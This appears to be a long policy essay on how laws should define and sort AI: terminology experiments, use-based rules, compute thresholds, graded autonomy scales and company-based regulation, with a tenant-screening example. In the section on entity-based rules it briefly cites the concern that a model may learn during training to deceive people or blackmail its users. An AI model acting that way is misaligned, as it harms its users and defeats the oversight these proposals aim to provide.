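People who read the catastrophe headlines became more concerned about catastrophe and stayed just as concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that worry about one does not reduce worry about the other. Whatever they had read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, but it has limits. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas AI Now is describing years of repetition. They could also rate every risk as serious in a questionnaire, while a legislative committee with time for ten hearings or a newspaper with two technology reporters has to choose among risks. Finally, the experiments measured the public's feelings, and AI Now's complaint is mostly about governments and investors.

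The evidence on whether attention to AGI distracts governments from regulating predictive AI is mixed. In the EU, duties on the developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, while the rules for AI in hiring and benefits will wait until December 2027. The gap could reflect distraction, but the EU wrote both sets of rules into the same act, and the European Commission justified the delay largely by pointing to late technical standards. The three main proposals on frontier AI in the US Congress also leave out ordinary predictive systems. Attention to AGI would explain that omission only if Congress would otherwise have regulated credit scores, and its record gives little reason to think it would have.

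California offers evidence against this. On the day Newsom signed the order about terminology, he also signed several AI laws. One stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, and another requires gene synthesis companies to screen their customers and the products they ship, according to the Governor of California. The first addresses a harm that predictive software can already cause, and the second guards against a biological catastrophe. So at least one legislature could address both kinds of risk in the same session. A stronger test would compare the hours that parliaments spent on welfare, hiring and policing software before and after AGI became a popular subject.

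### What a change of words does to people's judgment

The fourth premise, that clearer words would reduce errors, has had the least direct testing, though experiments show that words affect how people judge a system. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision-making systems to people and varied only the name, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In the first study, of 397 people, the name changed how complex they thought a system was. In the second, 622 people evaluated systems in particular uses, and the name affected how much they trusted them.

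The researchers conclude that studies of public attitudes may disagree simply because one asked about "algorithms" and another about "AI", and that an organisation can choose a name strategically. For example, a welfare office that wants people to accept its fraud-detection model could use whichever term the public responds to best, without changing the software.

A later experiment found that the term "AI" can put customers off. For a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu showed people descriptions of products, such as a smart television, that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the product less. The effect was stronger for products where a failure would be risky or expensive. Both experiments came before the executive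 order, so they can't show whether "Super Intelligence" would attract people or frighten them.

These results suggest that terms matter, but they don't establish the fourth premise. A different word may change how people feel about a system without helping them understand it. For example, people may trust a system more when it is called an "algorithm" rather than an "AI" without learning anything about its error rate. To test the premise, researchers could give legislators' aides a summary of a bill that says "AI" in half the copies and "software that scores benefit claims" in the other half. They could then ask the aides which of ten systems the bill covers and count the wrong answers for each version.

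The closest evidence favours specific descriptions over better category names. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people resisted a persuasive chatbot better when a notice revealed its aim, but not when a label only identified its messages as AI-generated.

Legal theory gives another reason to expect only modest gains from more precise terms. In 1958 the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. English has separate words for all of these, but the answer still depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is quiet, an electric car may be less of a problem than a child's noisy toy. Similarly, a law that said "generative AI" instead of "AI" would still leave a court to decide whether it covered a language model that ranks job applicants.

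A more modest remedy is to define "AI" anew whenever its meaning matters. Bender (2026), a linguist, argues that "artificial intelligence" resists definition because people keep giving it different meanings, so a discussion without its own working definition risks incoherence. A working definition would have helped in the RAISE Act debate. If speakers had agreed at the start that "AI" meant models above the bill's thresholds, the invoice firm would have been irrelevant.

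### The case for keeping the word broad

Precise words can also make political agreement harder. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas address the split between people who worry about AI's present effects and those who worry about its long-term ones. They recommend what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

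A duty to report serious incidents could work this way. A civil rights group might want reports of biased hiring software, and a researcher who fears loss of control might want reports of agents that deceive their users. Both would have a reason to support a single bill on "AI incidents", whereas separate bills for each kind of system might each attract half the support and fail.

Broad terms can help build wide coalitions, but they aren't always necessary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Although superintelligence is a narrow term, the signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Unlike a short public statement,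 Sanders and Casar's bill has to specify which systems it covers, and some of the signatories may find its definition much too broad.

Sharp categories can also help someone avoid responsibility for present harms. An agency can respond to complaints about an automated system by saying that it is only statistics, or only a set of rules, so concerns about AI don't apply. A benefit office could use the EU's guidelines to argue this about logistic regression. The software behind the Robodebt letters was too simple to count as AI, but it still harmed the people it accused.

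The same move can be used against warnings about the future, and here the critics of blurring have also made mistakes. Kaiser contrasted generative AI with AGI partly by using the nickname "stochastic parrots", which suggests a system that repeats language without understanding it, and attributed a "lack of intelligence" to such systems. AI Now cited scholars who hold that large models cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile with a language model's discovery of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who relied on them in 2023 to decide which dangers to ignore would have been badly prepared for 2026.

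Bender's objection to the single word has a similar weakness. She argues that protein folding, chess, translation and conversation are done by separate, purpose-built systems, and that one name for all of them creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. This is true of protein folding and chess. But one general-purpose model now translates, converses, writes software and proves theorems. Using a different name for each of these abilities would obscure the fact that one product combines them, and that combination makes such a model hard to regulate.

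Both kinds of dismissal depend on the category, so they become harder once somebody describes what the system does. A minister who denies that a program is AI would find it harder to deny that it divides a year's wages by 26 and sends out debt notices based on the result. The journalist who questioned Mullin could have asked whether an automated agent had changed the network's settings before the flights stopped. That question would have given Mullin no term to correct, and investigators could later have checked his answer.

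## Should law sort AI by kind at all?

Electric and petrol cars work differently, but the same speed limits apply to both because a pedestrian is no safer being hit by an electric car. Governments write separate rules only where the type of engine matters, as with exhaust fumes.

A person can accept that predictive models, generative models and goal-directed systems work and fail differently, yet reject the claim that statutes should use those kinds to decide who has duties. Wang and colleagues largely take this position. They set out four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI, but advise lawmakers to base most rules on what a system is used for and what it does to people.

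### Rules about uses and effects

A rule about refusing tenants can apply whether the landlord relied on a regression, a chatbot or a paper checklist, so nobody has to argue about whether the software counts as AI. Colorado's new law on consequential decisions partly takes this approach. As National Law Review points out, the statute regulates "automated decision-making technology" and avoids the term "artificial intelligence".

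Wang and colleagues use the EU's law on genetically modified crops to show what can happen when a rule singles out a technique. The law targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, which joins pieces of DNA in a laboratory. Seed producers responded by turning to mutagenesis, exposing plants to radiation or chemicals that cause random genetic changes. This also produces crops with commercially useful traits, and the risks to food safety and the environment may be as great or greater. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such workarounds "perverse innovations" because they comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

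The example slightly overstates the law's effect, because breeders were irradiating plants decades before recombinant DNA existed. But the law did make that older method more attractive, and AI developers could face a similar incentive. If duties began at 10^26 training operations, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 could avoid those duties by cutting the run by a tenth, and the model would be almost as capable.

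Wang and colleagues also object that a compute threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute and catch a harmless climate model. The climate model is a problem only if compute is the sole test, and California and the EU also require the model to be general-purpose.

Wang and colleagues would still allow technical proxies as a last resort, if three conditions hold:

1. A rule about uses or effects is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
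2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the harm it may do.

Credit scoring fails the first condition, because lending law can forbid a discriminatory refusal whatever software produced it. Sexual deepfakes of real people come much closer to meeting all three. Punishing the maker does not undo the harm, which is well documented. A compulsory filter in image generators would be a small burden on other users, though the filters built so far have not fully worked.

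For frontier models, most of the disagreement over the second condition is about how plausible a catastrophe is. Whether the third is met depends on which duty the law imposes, since a safety report costs far less than a licence.

Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an intention to an idea, then to data such as a pathogen's genome, a live organism and its release. Lack of knowledge, money or materials can stop a person at any of these steps. A regulator should work out which of these obstacles the existing rules rely on and whether AI removes them. A chatbot that explains published research to a beginner weakens rules that depend on keeping knowledge scarce. It weakens rules that make suppliers check their customers much less, unless it also finds a route that uses uncontrolled materials.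 A legislature worried about pathogens might therefore get more protection from checks on suppliers than from another rule about chatbots.

### What a rule about uses can miss

Some dangers arise before anyone has declared a use for a model. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its users will have little ability to notice or fix this. It makes no sense to make customers responsible for preventing a model from blackmailing them. A developer could also create risks without selling anything, by running a powerful model internally for months or letting a foreign spy steal its research methods.

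A defender of use-based rules could answer that training is itself an activity, which the law can regulate as it regulates uranium enrichment. But regulators can't inspect every student's training run, so the law would have to specify which runs count. The obvious criterion is size, which is again a technical proxy.

Rules about uses can also be burdensome. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs or services. It also covered small choices leading to the final decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company that advertises a vacancy on social media relies on an algorithm to decide who sees it, and so might have needed both documents. Facebook's delivery system has steered some job advertisements mostly towards men,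 so this result is less absurd than they suggest. But an employer who paid for an advertisement could hardly have written a useful assessment of Facebook's algorithm.

A law based on how AI is used will therefore still lead to disputes over what it covers. Lawyers will argue about whether a score "materially influenced" a decision, as they now argue about whether a regression is AI. But the first question is about what happened to a particular person, and a court can hear evidence on that.

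Several recent proposals combine rules on frontier AI with rules on how people use AI, each for different purposes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, recommends frontier rules that complement rules on uses. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would limit frontier laws to exceptional dangers and leave discrimination and surveillance to laws about how people use a system. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate domestic uses but thinks frontier development is hard to control by traditional means, partly because compliance is so difficult to verify.

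### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold relies on dangerous abilities taking a lot of computation to create. Better algorithms and training data reduce the amount needed each year. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today, five times a threshold of 10^26. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years it is:

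> compute needed = 5 × 10^26 / r^t

A new model with the same ability escapes the threshold when this falls below 10^26, after ln 5 / ln *r* years. If *r* is 3, that is about a year and a half (1.609 / 1.099).

Nobody knows how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they become about 3 times as efficient each year, based on the cost of running models, not training them. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a figure that might be as high as 60, but the same analysis gives 16 if it uses the median.

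| Assumed fall in compute needed | Time until an equally capable model escapes |
|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 28 months |
| 3 times a year | 18 months |
| 10 times a year | 8 months |
| 50 times a year | 5 months |

Developers can speed this up by *distillation*, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

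The threshold still covers the newest and strongest models, because developers also keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The threshold misses next year's models that match this year's leading model with less compute. That matters a great deal if the concern is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because that ability stays dangerous however old it is. It matters less if the concern is behaviour that appears only in systems more capable than any before them.

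Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth gives legislators a good reason to raise the threshold, although they also have a good reason to lower it.

People also disagree about which operations to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but pre-training alone is below it. The preamble to the EU's act favours counting everything, while some researchers would count only pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how a regulator should treat failed runs that engineers restart, or a model that keeps learning after release.

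Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it worked through problems at length. Ball and Ramakrishnan say its training compute almost certainly fell below the threshold California was then considering.

### The threshold as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Tests of a model's abilities would then determine which safeguards its developer needs.

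For that limited purpose, compute has advantages that other measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing any of the developer's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a harmless model would only have to pass some tests. It does less to answer the concern that they miss dangerous ones, since a regulator who relies on the filter will never examine a dangerous model below the threshold.

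The usual remedy is to update the threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, say that any threshold should come with a mechanism for doing so. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, while California's law, according to Maldonado, requires only an annual reassessment. With a tenfold fall each year, even an annual update would leave a gap of several months in the example above.

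The definition could also update automatically as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This keeps the group small, but a company could drop out of it simply because a rival released something better, and a model that could help with a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, even if it no longer counts as frontier AI. Maldonado would have a federal agency define the category by dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan both worry that rules triggered by dangerous abilities discourage developers from looking for them.

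Caputo (2025) explains that compute looked so suitable at first because regulators could see who was buying enormous numbers of chips and roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. In early 2025 he saw growing evidence that progress was ceasing to depend on ever larger pre-training runs. Large runs have continued, so compute can still be used to identify the leading developers, but it is a less informative measure of everyone else than it used to be.

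### Graded scales

Engin and Hand would keep legal categories but base them on continuous measurements, as doctors do when they call patients with a body mass index above 30 obese. Their three scales are decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. A bank's fraud software scores low on decision authority if it flags payments for an employee to check. If the bank lets the software decline payments by itself, the score rises and the safeguards should increase, although the model has not changed.

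The approach is most useful where a system's official role no longer matches its real one. Suppose doctors reject 15% of a diagnostic program's suggestions in its first month and 1% a year later. Officially, the program still only gives advice, but in practice it may now be making the diagnosis. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals regularly audit how often doctors reject the program's suggestions, and strengthen the rules for appeals and responsibility as the program approaches a set threshold.

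A low override rate can also mean that the program has improved. To find out which is true, the hospital could slip in some wrong suggestions and count how many the doctors catch. A legal threshold based on override rates alone would be easy to cheat, since a manager could tell staff to reject one suggestion in ten at random.

Engin and Hand acknowledge that nobody has validated measures for their scales yet. They compare the scales to economic indicators such as inflation, which statisticians also had to construct from several components. But inflation figures come from a national office with no stake in the result, while companies would be measuring themselves.

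One objection is that moving thresholds would leave companies unsure of the rules. Engin and Hand reply that a company would at least know the current thresholds and how regulators might change them. That may not reassure a small supplier, which can plan around a list of regulated uses but not around a score that rises when its customers' staff stop paying attention. Engin and Hand also suggest a more modest version that seems much easier to put into law. Fixed categories such as the EU's would set the minimum duties, and the scales would adjust oversight within each category.

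### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies that build the most advanced systems, instead of sorting AI by model or use. They think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. Drug regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. Financial regulators supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

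In their sample wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its duties could then extend beyond particular models to protecting research secrets, vetting employees and monitoring systems the company uses internally. The company would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or running, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

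A developer might try to evade the rule by splitting up the company and putting $600 million of research into each of two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

Dangerous abilities that spread to smaller developers are a harder problem for a spending threshold, which goes out of date in much the same way as a compute threshold. If the compute needed falls tenfold in a year, a result that required a $1 billion training run requires one costing $100 million or less a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough then, and say they have no very good answer. They recommend investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would need special supervision anyway.

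*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few weeks before the Carnegie paper, expressed caution about general thresholds based on the developer. California then passed a law that combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that spends billions of investors' money but has nothing to sell, while a spending threshold would cover it.

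The debate has since moved on to what the covered companies should have to do. A rule could cover the right companies and still require them only to publish their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The advocacy group says that over two years each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own commitments.

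One proposal under consideration in the US government is a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance. In the version Lawfare describes, its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect that the industry would either capture such a body or be stifled by its rules. Defenders answer that every regulator faces both dangers and that careful design can limit them.

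### One tenant-screening company, four approaches

Suppose a 12-person company in Denver downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old rental records and sells landlords a score for each applicant. The model's original developer used 4 × 10^25 operations to train it and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. One landlord rejects every applicant who scores below 60.

The fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the compute. If the model has 70 billion parameters and the company fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, the usual estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 50 million, or about 2 × 10^19 operations, which is roughly a five-millionth of 10^26.

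| Approach | Original developer | Screening company | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about uses, such as Colorado's | Probably nothing, if it did not offer the model for housing decisions | Documentation and records | Notice, an explanation of a refusal, human review |
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | Nothing, because the model is below the line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Graded scales | Little, unless the law makes it share information about the model | Measure how independently the score is produced and report changes | Track how often staff overrule the score, and add safeguards as its real authority grows |
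| Company-based rule with a $1 billion trigger | Safety procedures, security and regular reports on dangerous abilities | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the rule about uses is certain to help a refused applicant. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) confirms that Colorado's new law still applies to housing and that the outputs it covers include predictions and recommendations. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the law places duties on both developers and the businesses that deploy the technology. The screening company therefore has duties even if someone else trained the original model, and so does a landlord who relies on the screening company.

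The law protects applicants less than the 2024 version did. According to Davis Polk, the legislature dropped compulsory impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Under this law, the screening company therefore doesn't have to check in advance whether its scores disadvantage some groups. Fair housing law still prohibits discrimination, but an applicant would have to discover it first. The law's start in January also depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules, which were still in draft in August. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start.

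The graded scales would capture changes in how people use a tool, which the other approaches miss. If the landlord's staff used to read every file and now refuse anyone who scores below 60, the score has gained authority without any change to the software. Engin and Hand do not settle who would owe the resulting duties, so a statute would have to divide them between the landlord, who knows how staff use the score, and the company, which knows how the tool works.

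A legislature that looks at the whole chain might decide to regulate something other than AI. Suppose the rental records include eviction cases that the tenant won. The model learns to treat anyone with a case on file as risky, so it rejects tenants who did nothing wrong. A law sealing the cases that tenants won would prevent this error whether a landlord uses this model, a competitor's regression or a manual search of court records.

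If somebody instead downloads the same model, removes its safeguards and uses it to plan cyberattacks, Colorado's law doesn't apply, the model is still below the compute threshold, and the attacker won't report an override rate. Only the company-based rule applies to the original developer before it publishes the weights. If a smaller developer with a research budget of $200 million released an equally capable model a year later, none of the four rules would make it test the model first.
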